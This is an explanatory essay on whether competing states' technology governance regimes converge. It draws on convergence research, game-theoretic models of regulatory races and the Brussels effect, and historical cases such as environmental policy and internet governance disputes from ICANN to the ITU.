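# Do Rival Governance Regimes Converge under Competition? Evidence from Past Technologies

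## What does it mean for rival governance regimes to converge?

A governance regime is the set of laws, institutions and working practices that a state or group of states uses to govern a technology. The United States, the European Union and China each have one for telephone networks and for genetically modified crops, and each is building one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two regimes are rivals when the states behind them compete over the technology's market, over its military uses, or for influence over third countries that have not yet chosen whose rules to follow. Regimes converge when they become more similar over time and diverge when they become less similar.

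Political scientists have studied convergence since the early 1960s but have not settled whether to expect it. Much of their work concerns European integration and globalisation, so it deals more with partners than with adversaries. *Introduction* (Knill, 2005), which opens a journal issue on convergence, describes one camp that finds countries adopting strikingly similar policies and another that starts from national institutions and finds countries diverging under the same outside pressures. Pluemper and Schneider (2009), in *The analysis of policy convergence*, reported almost equal numbers of studies on each side and suspected that the split was partly due to the usual way of measuring convergence.

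### The parts of a regime

Separating the parts of a regime, which can change independently, resolves some of the disagreement. Under Knill's definition, policies converge if they become more alike in even one characteristic, such as their objectives, their instruments or the settings of those instruments. Four parts matter for rival regimes. Goals are the purposes of the rules, such as keeping fraudulent websites away from the public. Instruments are the means, such as a licence, a blocking order or an audit. Strictness is how much an instrument demands, such as how many sites it covers, how large a fine it imposes or how low a limit it sets. Safeguards are limits on the use of an instrument, such as a court order, publication or a right of appeal.

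Environmental policy differs greatly from internet blocking, but researchers have measured it unusually well, and there the first three parts converged to different degrees. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2014), in *Is there convergence of national environmental policies?*, followed 40 policies in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000. The average policy was in place in 11% of the countries in 1970 and in 78% in 2000. If having a policy at all is a rough sign of a shared goal, the countries converged a great deal on goals.

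Convergence was less consistent for policy instruments. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger, in *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*, compared the main instrument that each country used for a given problem. For zinc discharged into rivers and lakes, countries moved from five kinds of instrument to one, the binding standard. For renewable electricity, they split, and by 2000 eleven relied mainly on subsidies or tax relief and nine on a legal obligation to buy the power. For carbon dioxide from heavy industry, the number of main instruments in use rose from three in 1990 to seven in 2000, even as many more countries took up the problem. The strictness of policies hardly converged by the usual measure.

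In *Theoretical framework*, Holzinger and Knill expected convergence to be strongest on whether a policy exists and weakest on its exact settings. They reasoned that two governments become similar in having a policy as soon as both act on a problem. Exact settings, such as limit values, can match only if the governments already have the same policy and the same instrument, and even then each could choose any number.

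That scheme leaves out safeguards. They aren't needed to compare rules on zinc in rivers, but they matter when an instrument affects what people may say, read or keep private. Suppose that two states try to stop online fraud by ordering internet providers to block listed addresses, and that each list has 500 addresses. In the first state, an official adds an address and tells no one. In the second, a judge has to approve each order, the list is public, and the owner of a site can appeal. A comparison of goals, instruments and strictness would find the two regimes identical, but they differ in what each government can do next with its blocking system. To add a newspaper to the list, a minister in the first state needs only to instruct an official, while a minister in the second must persuade a judge and then defend the decision in public.

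Statutes alone don't show whether such a difference is real. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, compare only the policies that governments adopt, and concede that adoption is a poor predictor of implementation. For example, a law may require court approval, but this is no safeguard in practice if the court approves every request within minutes. The definition of a regime therefore includes working practices, although they are much harder to score than laws.

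### Measuring the change

We can score each state from 0 to 10 on one part of its regime, such as strictness. We call the score *x*, the number of states *n* and their average score *m*. Researchers look for convergence in several ways.

Sigma-convergence is a fall in the spread of the scores. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a state and the average:

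σ = √[ Σ(*x* − *m*)² / *n* ]

If σ is smaller at the end of the period than at the start, the states have converged in this sense. Dividing σ by *m* gives the coefficient of variation, which can be compared across policies such as noise limits and fuel taxes.

Beta-convergence is catching up: states that start low rise faster than states that start high. To test for it, one fits a straight line to the data,

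change in *x* = *a* + *b* × (starting *x*)

and checks whether *b* is below zero. Delta-convergence is a fall in the average distance to some model, *x*\*, which might be the strictest state or a rival's rulebook:

δ = Σ|*x* − *x*\*| / *n*

A full description of convergence also includes its direction and scope. Direction is whether the average *m* rises or falls. Scope, as Holzinger and Knill use the word, is how many of the countries and policies under study a given cause of convergence affects.

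Here are four imaginary states with scores for strictness and, separately, for safeguards.

| State | Strictness, start | Strictness, end | Safeguards, start | Safeguards, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.16 |

The states' strictness scores start 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the average. The squares of those distances add up to 20, so their mean is 5 and the standard deviation is the square root of 5, or about 2.24. At the end every score is half a point from the average, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The average has also risen from 5 to 5.5, so the states have converged upward.

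The other measures also show convergence, but to different degrees. The slope *b* is −0.8, which indicates strong catching up. The average distance to a model score of 8, where the strictest state (D) began, falls only modestly, from 3 to 2.5, because D moved away from the model. Convergence can therefore be "upward" even when the strictest state becomes less strict.

The states converge on strictness but diverge on safeguards, where the average stays at 5 while the standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 3.16. State A has become nearly as strict as state D and has given up almost all the limits on its own power, while D has added to its own limits. Someone who looked only at strictness would see clear convergence. If each state's two scores are averaged into a single index, the spread of that index rises from 1.46 to 1.82, a mild divergence that describes neither strictness nor safeguards.

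Three other patterns can be mistaken for convergence. If the four states had moved from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 4, 6, 8 and 10, all of them would be stricter, but the spread would still be 2.24. This common movement can look like convergence when every government in the news is tightening its rules. If they had moved to 2, 2, 8 and 8, the states within each pair would have become identical while the overall spread rose to 3. This pattern matters a good deal for rival regimes, since allies may copy one another and leave a wider gap between the camps. A laggard can also move much faster than another state without narrowing the gap. If one state goes from 4 to 9 while another goes from 6 to 7, the first overtakes the second and the gap is still two points.

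"Upward" convergence means movement toward stricter rules, which are not necessarily better. Holzinger and Knill give the example of media regulation, where restricting harmful content conflicts with protecting freedom of information, so the strictest rules on content may protect that freedom least.

A new technology raises a more basic difficulty. Hardly any state has a law at the outset, so researchers must decide whether two states without one count as alike. Holzinger (2006), in *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis*, scored the 40 environmental policies both ways. When pairs of countries with no policy counted as unlike, similarity rose from 3% of its possible maximum in 1970 to 65% in 2000, a large convergence. When they counted as alike, it fell from 82% to 74%, a slight divergence. Holzinger sensibly prefers the first method, because the countries were visibly building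 up the same set of policies.

Countries that adopt a rule late also distort averages. The average limit for coliform bacteria in bathing water rose from 1,000 per 100 millilitres in 1970 to 8,000 in 2000, even though protection spread over the same period. In 1970 only Finland and Sweden had a limit. Both later relaxed theirs, and the other countries in Holzinger's chart adopted limits for the first time. Most of these new limits were looser than the original Finnish and Swedish ones, which raised the average. Holzinger and colleagues still described the change in 2014 as an apparent race to the bottom. When comparing rival regimes, it is safer to report adoption separately and then compare strictness among the states that had a rule from the start.

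### Two hypotheses

The convergence hypothesis is that competition over a technology makes rival regimes more alike, because governments copy what seems to work or because firms push for one set of rules. The divergence hypothesis is that rival regimes stay different or become more so, because each state responds to competition through its own institutions and for its own ends.

The first claim would be weaker if rivalry grew and governments had time to change their laws, but the gap between the rivals held steady or widened on the questions where they competed hardest. The second would be weaker if states with different institutions moved closer together and stayed there, provided that this convergence extended to their instruments and safeguards and was strongest where competition was strongest.

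Either hypothesis can be made to look right by choosing which part of the regimes to compare. Nearly every government wants safe networks and safe food, so shared goals are weak evidence for convergence. Differences in exact strictness do little to support the divergence hypothesis, because even close partners seldom match on it. Instruments and safeguards are a better test than either goals or strictness. A government that changes its instruments or safeguards usually has to change who holds power over the technology, which it is unlikely to do by accident.

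### Similarity without competition

Both hypotheses are about the effect of competition, but a fall in the spread of scores does not show what caused it. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) quotes the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, responding to the rain and not to each other. A wave of online fraud, or a terrorist attack that alarms several governments in the same month, can likewise lead countries to pass similar laws even if their officials never looked at one another's drafts. Holzinger and Knill therefore list independent problem-solving as a cause of convergence separate from regulatory competition, in which states adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, investment or market share.

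The opposite mistake is to treat every adoption as a separate decision. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, discuss an old difficulty in comparing societies, named after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton, which is that the cases may not be independent. If ten countries have the same law, one may have devised it and the other nine copied it. Even then, the copying may have nothing to do with rivalry. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, would reserve the word "diffusion" for the process by which governments influence one another without coordinating, not for the cluster of similar reforms that may result.

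If competition causes convergence, rules exposed to it should grow alike faster than rules sheltered from it. Environmental data allow a test of this, and the results count against the hypothesis. Knill and colleagues found that the coefficient of variation, which rises as countries diverge, went from 0.20 in 1970 to 0.72 in 2000 for product standards, which bear directly on trade. For policies unrelated to trade, it fell from 0.72 in 1980 to 0.48 in 2000. Latecomers account for part of the rise in product standards, but even among countries that already had such standards in 1980, the coefficient rose from 0.38 to 0.53. The finding is not secure, since Holzinger and colleagues report that comparing countries in pairs, which is less affected by outliers and latecomers, shows considerable convergence in strictness in all three decades.

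Using data up to 2005, Holzinger and Sommerer found that standards were rising but could detect no effect of economic competition on them. Harmonisation, the adoption of similar rules because an international agreement or body requires them, did have an effect. In *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* they add that governments seek harmonisation when competition is imminent, so competition may work indirectly, by leading states to negotiate. Rivals have fewer forums for such negotiations. Most of the 24 countries studied belonged to the European Union or were joining it, and nothing comparable binds Washington and Beijing.

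Evidence about actual rivals has to come from technologies they have competed over, and four have a long enough history to be useful. Internet governance covers the management of the network's shared system of names and addresses, as well as each state's control over what its residents can reach. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the holder of a key can read them. Police and intelligence services want to read that traffic, which has long put them in conflict with firms and customers who want secure products. Biotechnology, the deliberate alteration of living things, has raised much the same questions for different governments about crops, food and human embryos. Telecom standards are the technical specifications that let phones and networks from different makers work together, and they become more useful to each user as more people adopt them.

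## Why might competition make rules alike, and why might it not?

Competition can affect a government's rules in several ways. A government may loosen a rule to keep a factory, tighten one so that its exporters can sell abroad, or copy a rival's research programme for fear of losing a war. These responses have different results, as do treaties and other causes that don't depend on competition. To tell these causes apart in the historical cases, we need to know how much convergence each would produce, and in which direction.

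### The race to the bottom

Regulatory competition begins with investment that can move. Suppose that states A and B each choose a strict or a lax rule for one industry, and that six units of investment could go to either. If their rules match, each gets three units. If only one state is lax, it draws two units away from the other, and the split is five to one. A strict rule also gives a state's residents protection worth one unit. Adding investment and protection gives these payoffs, with A's first:

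| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A lax | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If regime B is strict, regime A gets 5 from a lax rule and 4 from a strict one. If B is lax, A gets 3 from a lax rule and 2 from a strict one. A therefore does better with a lax rule whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so the two regimes converge on lax rules and get 3 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

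The result depends on the numbers in the example. A lax rule is the better choice here because it draws in two units of investment and gives up only one unit of protection. If it drew in only half a unit, A would do better by staying strict whatever its neighbour did. It would get 4 rather than 3.5 against a strict neighbour, and 3.5 rather than 3 against a lax one, so no race would start. In practice, environmental rules may cost a firm too little, compared with its other expenses, to decide where it invests. Holzinger and Knill, in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, mention this among the reasons why researchers have found so little sign of a race to the bottom.

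Repeated dealings can also keep rules strict. Suppose each state threatens to go lax permanently as soon as the other does. Undercutting then gains one unit in the first year and loses one unit in every later year. If a state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, the losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d* / (1 − *d*), which at least cancels the gain when *d* is at least ½. So states that expect to deal with each other for a long time can both stay strict. But the threat works only if each state can see whether the other enforces its rule, which is hard when rivals do not admit each other's inspectors.

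Whether competition loosens or tightens rules depends on what they cover. Holzinger and Knill expect downward pressure on rules about how firms make things, such as limits on sulphur dioxide from large combustion plants. A filter makes steel more expensive, and a foreign steelmaker without one can still sell in the same market. When a rule covers the product itself, a strict state can often cite health or environmental grounds to turn away imports that fail its standard. Foreign makers then gain nothing in that market from lax rules at home. When California tightened its limits on car exhaust, it could apply them to foreign makers too, and most other US states soon followed. Manufacturers did not want the expense of licensing a car several times.

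Neither kind of race should occur where trade barriers separate the markets or where the rule costs firms little. Neither should occur between centrally planned economies, so the theory of regulatory competition explains almost nothing about the Soviet bloc.

### The Brussels effect

Like California, the European Union influences rules outside its borders, but on a larger scale. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) described how EU rules spread to firms and legal systems elsewhere without the EU having to seek anyone's cooperation. The process begins when a firm decides how many versions of a product to make.

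Take a firm that sells in a strict market and a lax one, and already makes a version that meets the strict rule. It can sell that version in the lax market too, at an extra compliance cost of *c* per unit. Or it can develop a second, laxer version at a fixed cost *F*. If it sells *q* units in the lax market, a single strict version is cheaper when

*c* × *q* < *F*, or *q* < *F* / *c*

If a second version costs 30 million and strict compliance costs 2 per unit, the break-even point is 15 million units sold in the lax market. A firm that sells 10 million units there would pay 20 million to make them all compliant, so it saves 10 million by keeping one strict version. If it sells 20 million units there, compliance would cost 40 million, so it saves 10 million by making a second version for that market.

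A large lax market therefore weakens the Brussels effect, and a strict rule should spread more easily to small countries than to a rival whose market is as big as the rule-maker's own. If buyers in the lax market would pay 1 more per unit for the strict version, the net cost of compliance falls to 1 and the break-even point doubles to 30 million units. Network effects, which make a standard more useful to each user as more people adopt it, also favour a single version. This calculation doesn't apply if one state forbids what the other requires, because no single version can comply with both rules. A single messaging product can't delete every message immediately for one government and store every message for another, so the company has to split the product or leave a market.

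*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets further conditions that must hold before a firm makes this calculation. The strict jurisdiction needs a market that firms can't afford to leave, agencies able to enforce its rules, and voters or officials who prefer strictness. It also has to regulate something that can't move away. A food safety rule is easier to export than a tax on financial trades, because capital can move to another jurisdiction while consumers stay where they are. Market power also varies by industry. An EU directive on scrapped cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but it barely affected American ones, which sold virtually no cars in Europe.

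The Brussels effect pushes toward stricter rules, but firms' conduct may converge far more than the law. Bradford distinguishes the *de facto* Brussels effect, in which firms follow the EU rule everywhere, from the *de jure* effect, in which other governments enact it. The first often happens without the second. Exporters that already pay for strict compliance have a reason to lobby for the same rule at home, so that their domestic competitors must pay too. But their government's regime doesn't change unless it adopts the rule.

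### Treaties, copying, pressure and rivalry

The effect of harmonisation is easier to predict because the agreement sets out what states must do. If a treaty requires the four imaginary states, whose strictness scores began at 2, 4, 6 and 8, to score exactly 5, all the spread disappears and the average stays at 5. If it makes 5 a minimum, the scores become 5, 5, 6 and 8. The average rises to 6, and the standard deviation falls from 2.24 to 1.22. Holzinger and Knill generally expect this pattern, with more convergence where the text is precise and someone can enforce it. They also expect the compromise to favour the more powerful states.

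A binding agreement can take two states out of the prisoner's dilemma, raising each state's payoff from 3 to 4. *Competition, cooperation and communication* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) argues that several causes usually act at once, which may be why the predicted race to the bottom so rarely appears. If so, stable rules don't prove that there was no downward pressure, since a treaty may have held it back.

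Policy diffusion works through information. A government may study a foreign law and judge that it would work at home, or it may copy a popular law because it has little time or fears being left behind. Holzinger and Knill expect most diffusion between countries that share a language, a culture or a legal tradition and whose officials meet often. Rivals tend to have fewer of these ties, so diffusion may make allies' rules more alike without narrowing the gap between rival camps. A government can also learn from a rival what to avoid, which makes their rules differ. Whether diffusion raises or lowers standards is unpredictable, except that international bodies which rank countries against the best performer tend to pull standards up.

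In imposition, a stronger state or a lender requires a government to adopt a policy in exchange for something else, as when the International Monetary Fund attaches conditions to a loan. The weaker government has little room to modify the model, so it copies it closely, and the stronger party decides the direction of the change. Equally powerful rivals can't impose policies on each other, but each can impose them on the states that depend on it, which would produce two camps, each with uniform rules.

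Military and economic rivalry also gives governments a reason to copy each other that is unrelated to attracting firms. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that no higher government protects states, so those that fall behind suffer. States therefore imitate the most successful among them, above all in weapons and military organisation. Waltz was not writing about technology regulation, but if his argument holds there, rivals should become more alike in whatever seems to produce power, such as research funding, export controls or official access to data. They should also move towards the leader's practice, whether it is strict or lax. Fear of defeat gives a government no obvious reason to copy its rival's courts or rights of appeal, so these safeguards could remain different even as the other policies converge.

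When governments respond independently to the same problem, their policies converge the least. Most governments with an ageing population will change their pension schemes, but the new schemes may have little in common. Holzinger and Knill expect more similar policies only where the countries were already alike, and they don't predict which direction the policies will move.

### Reasons for regimes to stay apart

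Governments under the same pressure can adopt different rules because their domestic institutions differ. Bradford contrasts the EU's precautionary principle, under which reasonable grounds for concern can justify action, with the American practice of quantifying a risk first and weighing a rule's benefits against its costs. One system may therefore restrict a new product that the other allows on the same uncertain evidence, without either reacting to the other.

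Such differences tend to become harder to remove over time, which political scientists call path dependence. Courts add precedents to a rule, agencies hire specialists in it, and firms that have paid to comply defend it. Suppose a state would gain 10 units of benefit from adopting a rival's rule, and the burden of switching is 4 units plus 2 for every year its own rule has been in force. The state would gain from switching after one or two years, break even after three, and lose after that, even though it might have chosen the rival's rule at the outset. Holzinger and Knill therefore expect governments to borrow only part of a foreign model, or none of it, when the model would require far-reaching changes to existing institutions.

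The same costs give states a reason to fight over whose rule becomes the common one. Holzinger and colleagues describe how EU governments with elaborate environmental laws try to shape European proposals early, so that other members have to adjust instead.

Adjustment costs are also central to *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, in which the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the governments of the largest markets, then the United States and the EU, write the rules for everyone else. Globalisation increases what these governments gain from a common rule but does little to reduce the cost of changing their own. That cost is highest where people can't easily leave their line of work, as in farming, because they put their effort into politics instead. Each power accepts a common rule only if its gain exceeds its adjustment cost, so one unwilling great power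 is enough to prevent effective global rules.

The outcome then depends on the other states, and the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs internet governance* (2007) lists four possibilities. If the two powers agree and few others object strongly, they get harmonised rules. If they agree but many others object, they write the rules in a smaller club, as Drezner says they did for finance after the crises of the 1990s. If they disagree and each has allies, rival standards form, as with genetically modified crops, Drezner's main example. If they disagree and the other states' interests are scattered, the result is a "sham" standard, a principle that no one can enforce.

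Bradford disputes the claim that disagreement between governments leads to rival standards. Where the conditions for the Brussels effect hold, firms adopt the stricter rule whatever the governments think of each other. The break-even formula suggests that both views can be right, but about different products. Firms sell one version under two conflicting laws if a second version is expensive and the lax market is small, but they sell different versions if a second is cheap or the lax market is huge.

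In a reply published with Drezner's essay, the policy scholar Ann Florini objected that his theory can't start from states' interests, because those interests aren't fixed. A handful of American corporations persuaded their own government, and then the EU through their European peers, to write patent protection into world trade rules. Campaigners for AIDS patients later pushed drug companies into dropping a legal case against South Africa. Drezner concedes that medicines may be an exception, but adds that the US and the EU afterwards narrowed the public health exemption the campaigners had won. Florini's objection is serious for anyone testing the theory, because a researcher who infers the powers' preferences from the outcome can never find the theory wrong. Evidence of those preferences has to come from before the outcome. Florini also expected China and India to become makers of global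 rules, and by Drezner's logic another great power would make agreement harder.

### The Cold War prediction

The best-known early forecast of convergence between rivals was about whole economies. In *Do Communist and Free Economies Show a Converging Pattern?* (1961), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued that they did. Capitalist countries were adding planning, public enterprises and welfare programmes. Communist countries would have to decentralise decisions, use market prices and allow some private property. Both would approach an optimal mixture of the two systems. Tinbergen was describing independent solutions to the shared problem of running an industrial economy more than an effect of rivalry. The idea also had a political purpose. *Sometime the Twain Shall Meet*, a chapter in a study of Tinbergen's career, traces it to an earlier argument for coexistence between the two nuclear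 powers and finds that it was not rooted in economic or sociological theory.

While the Soviet Union still existed, there was some evidence that its system and America's were becoming more alike. *Convergence*, a TIME essay from that period, pointed to a Soviet five-year plan that gave managers incentives and factories more freedom from central planners. It also noted how much regulation and welfare spending Americans had come to accept.

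In *Political Power: USA/USSR* (1964), Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington argued that the American and Soviet systems would both evolve without converging, because a modern economy would not by itself make the Communist Party share power. They added that most convergence theorists really expected the other side to give up its system. In *Konvergenz der Wirtschaftssysteme* (1972), Ritter argued that the best economic system depends on a society's goals, so two societies with different goals have no common optimum to move towards.

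By 1990 the Soviet Union and its allies were bringing back private firms, reducing planning, freeing prices and opening up to world trade. The Soviet state dissolved the following year. Tinbergen was right about the direction of change in the East, but Britain and other Western countries had moved away from the predicted mixture by selling state companies in the 1980s, so the two sides did not converge on it. The Communist Party kept its legal monopoly on power until 1990, through decades of intense rivalry, as Brzezinski and Huntington had expected. China then adopted markets on a far larger scale, but it kept one-party rule and did not limit state power to match. It is hard to say what part competition played even in the economic change, since central planning was also failing by its own standards.

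### The environmental evidence

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer's *Environmental Policy Convergence* (2008) compared possible causes of convergence more systematically, using the data on 40 policies in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000. The countries were fourteen EU members, Norway, Switzerland, five former communist states in central and eastern Europe, the United States, Mexico and Japan.

They compared all 276 pairs of countries on 89 items: whether each of the 40 policies existed, which instrument countries used for 28 of them, and the exact setting of 21. The average pair's similarity rose from 4% of the maximum in 1970 to 56% in 2000. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with the percentage-point rise in a pair's similarity over a decade, holding the other factors constant. With three decades of data for each pair, they had 828 observations.

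The table gives estimates from the model that includes all the factors. The last column multiplies each estimate by one standard deviation of its factor, to show what a typical difference between pairs would mean. For the EU, it compares pairs in which both countries were members with all other pairs.

| Factor | Estimate (standard error) | Effect of a typical difference, in points per decade |
|---|---|---|
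| Harmonisation: both in the EU | 3.037 (1.602) | 3.0 |
| Harmonisation: joining other international institutions | 0.484 (0.050) | 4.0 |
| Communication: shared membership of institutions | 0.116 (0.044) | 3.6 |
| Competition: trade between the two | 0.687 (0.611) | 1.1 |
| Competition: openness of both economies | 0.017 (0.025) | 0.4 |

Harmonisation and communication were both associated with faster convergence, although the EU estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Neither measure of competition had a clear effect. Trade-related policies ended up more alike than others (64% similarity against 38%), but competition may not explain this, because pairs of countries that traded more did not converge significantly faster on those policies.

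The result does not rule out an effect of competition. A standard 95% interval around the trade estimate runs from about −0.8 to 2.9 points for a typical difference, so trade might have mattered almost as much as EU membership. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each country appears in 23 pairs and the pairs are not independent. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that problem but expect the bias to be limited. Comparisons made ten years apart can also miss part of a race in which one state loosens its rule, a second loosens its own further and the first responds.

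Limits on the heavy metals that factories discharge into rivers are an example of convergence through communication. No international law required these limits, and the theory of regulatory competition predicts that such process rules will weaken, but they became stricter and more alike, and Hungary copied Germany's. Across all the policies, though, communication was associated with countries adopting the same policies, but not with similar settings for them. The measure of communication is also indirect, since it counts memberships in international institutions, weighted by how much contact each institution involves and how long a country has belonged. The researchers admit that this measure is hard to separate from harmonisation.

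Holzinger and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other fields. Environmental policy started almost from nothing in the 1970s, so governments were mostly filling gaps in their law. Taxation was already an old field, and they cite work by the political scientist Duane Swank in which competition drove the spread of neoliberal tax policy. A new technology resembles the environment in this respect, but the countries in the study were mostly partners, not rivals, and none risked losing a war by adopting strict environmental rules. Holzinger and colleagues also suspect that a race to the bottom may have occurred in enforcement, which their data do not cover. A government can adopt a strict standard for its reputation and then enforce it weakly to spare its own industry the cost.

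## Did rival states come to agree on who governs the internet?

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks whose owners have agreed to carry one another's traffic. These networks need to share addresses, names and protocols. Addresses are the numbers networks use to deliver data to the right place, so no two networks can use the same ones. People use names such as example.org so they don't have to remember those numbers. A computer turns a name into a number by working down a chain of directories that starts with the root zone, a short file listing who runs .org, .fr, .cn and every other ending. Protocols are the common procedures for exchanging data, such as splitting a message into packets and asking for any that go missing.

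No state can settle these matters alone. If two states used different root zones, the same domain name could lead to a bank in one country and a fraudster in the other. But a state needs nobody's consent to license networks on its territory, tell companies where to keep data or block traffic at its border. Rival states can therefore share every protocol while their citizens see very different internets. A test for convergence should thus consider shared protocols, international institutions and national rules separately.

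### Two models of control

Under the multi-stakeholder model, companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments jointly run the internet's shared parts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the protocols, lets anyone take part, decides by consensus and does not require networks to adopt the result. Under the other model, states decide among themselves, preferably in the United Nations or its telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). China and Russia defend this model by appealing to cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the networks, data and content on its territory without outside interference.

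Flonk, Jachtenfuchs and Obendiek (2020), in *Authority conflicts in internet governance*, call the two camps liberal and sovereigntist. Liberals see the internet as an opportunity and want to limit the state mostly to providing security and enforcing hard rules. Sovereigntists see it as a threat to domestic order and would give firms and experts an advisory role at most. The sovereigntist camp has included autocracies that wanted to protect their rule and developing countries, some of them democracies, that resented Western dominance.

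Flonk and colleagues studied four disputes between 2003 and 2018 and found that the liberal and sovereigntist camps changed only slowly. That finding depends partly on their definitions, which allow only two camps. They treat the European Union's heavier regulation of online platforms as a change within the liberal camp, but someone comparing policy instruments could count the same laws as a step towards the sovereigntists.

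The camps also disagree about what sovereignty includes. The Internet Governance Project's *The debate on sovereignty in cyberspace* (2024) responds to a book that counted the power to regulate global information flows as part of sovereignty. The reply accepts that a state controls its territory and excludes outside authorities, but denies that control over information follows from this, because liberal states long ago ceded much of that control to markets and civil society.

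### From ICANN to Tunis

The early system fitted neither model. The US government paid for much of the first network, and Jon Postel, a computer scientist working under contract, kept the lists of names and addresses. In 1998 the Clinton administration passed this work to a new non-profit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Companies, engineers and user groups shared in ICANN's decisions, as in the multi-stakeholder model, while governments could only advise. But the US Commerce Department kept the right to approve every change to the root zone, a power no other government had.

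Other governments challenged this at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China, Brazil and South Africa wanted an intergovernmental system, and the ITU supported them. The European Commission also proposed a larger role for governments, and the United States criticised the proposal as a concession to the sovereigntists. According to Flonk and colleagues, the Europeans eventually sided with Washington because they wanted private actors included and feared what China, Iran or Saudi Arabia would do with more authority.

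The resulting Tunis Agenda contained something for each camp. It recognised policy authority over the internet as the "sovereign right of States" and gave firms and civil society "important roles". ICANN stayed as it was. Governments also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where anyone can raise a problem, though it has no power to make binding decisions.

### The split in Dubai

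The camps split openly in December 2012, when ITU members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. About 90% of the proposed changes were uncontroversial. The rest included a Russian-led proposal to give states equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, and another to let governments know how traffic was routed. Even a clause on spam alarmed the United States, which feared that governments would use it to justify censorship.

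The dispute peaked over a non-binding resolution to give all governments "an equal role and responsibility for international internet governance". The head of the ITU had promised that there would be no votes, but the chairman asked delegates to raise their nameplates and then declared the resolution approved. Of the 144 states counted, 89 (62%) signed the revised treaty and 55 did not. ITU records show that 151 countries took part, so seven are in neither group.

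Democracies were on both sides of the vote. ITU's list of signatories includes Argentina, Brazil, Ghana and South Korea alongside China, Russia and Iran, while India, the United States, Japan and the EU did not sign. Speeches on the last night do not reliably show who signed. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) names Egypt among the countries that warned they would be unable to sign, yet Egypt is on the official list.

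The treaty was milder than the dispute over it. Its first article excludes the content of communications, and ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed* quotes a human rights commitment in the preamble. The revised rules took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted them, and the others kept the 1988 version. Flonk and colleagues consider this split the only clear case of fragmentation among the four disputes they studied. It changed little for users because networks exchange internet traffic mainly under private contracts.

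Governments were still arguing about the treaty when the ITU's top decision-making conference met in Doha in November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that an African group had proposed changing how members review it. Some members wanted to reopen negotiations and others wanted to end the review. The Internet Society, which campaigns for the multi-stakeholder model, opposed a new treaty conference in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* because it feared repeating the 2012 split. The meeting closed with 158 signatures from 179 attending states. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how delegates had settled the treaty question.

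The signatures in Doha show that the rivals remain in the same organisation. The Dubai dispute may still be unresolved, because the signatures covered the conference's work as a whole. The ITU's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term in Doha unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In 2022 she had beaten a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25.

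### The end of US stewardship

In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance online, which made the US government's special role harder to defend. In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give up its oversight of the root zone, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. ICANN's participants spent two years designing a replacement, and the US government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. ICANN now answers to its own participants, and governments are one group among several.

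The transfer made states more equal by taking a power away from the United States without giving it to any other state. This met the sovereigntists' complaint about inequality but did not give them the system they wanted. Flonk and colleagues conclude that the transfer strengthened the liberal camp. They also note that China has expressed support for ICANN, even as it has moved to require government licences for domain registration.

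### Security and cybercrime at the UN

The sovereigntists did better where no global institution yet existed. *Content control contestations* (Flonk, 2021) coded 2,533 passages from 152 documents to see how Russia and China promote norms for controlling content. The two states worked through regional organisations of like-minded states and through the UN, where they presented their proposals as matters of security. Regional agreement gave them a base of support for approaching a more divided audience.

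The UN's work on cyber conflict shows how far that audience overlapped. After a group of government experts failed in 2017 to agree on how international law applies to cyber operations, the United States and Russia each proposed a way forward. A General Assembly committee approved both plans in 2018, the American one with 139 votes and the Russian one with 109. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 states voted for both and evidently did not feel they had to choose a side. The rival processes were replaced in 2025 by one permanent UN body for cybersecurity, which states agreed on by consensus.

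The dispute over cybercrime followed a similar path, but it led to a second treaty. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, drew up the first, the Budapest Convention, in 2001. More than 60 states had joined by 2020, including the United States and Japan. Russia refused to sign it, mainly because one article allows investigators to reach data stored in another country without going through that country's government. Russia wanted a UN treaty instead, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting one.

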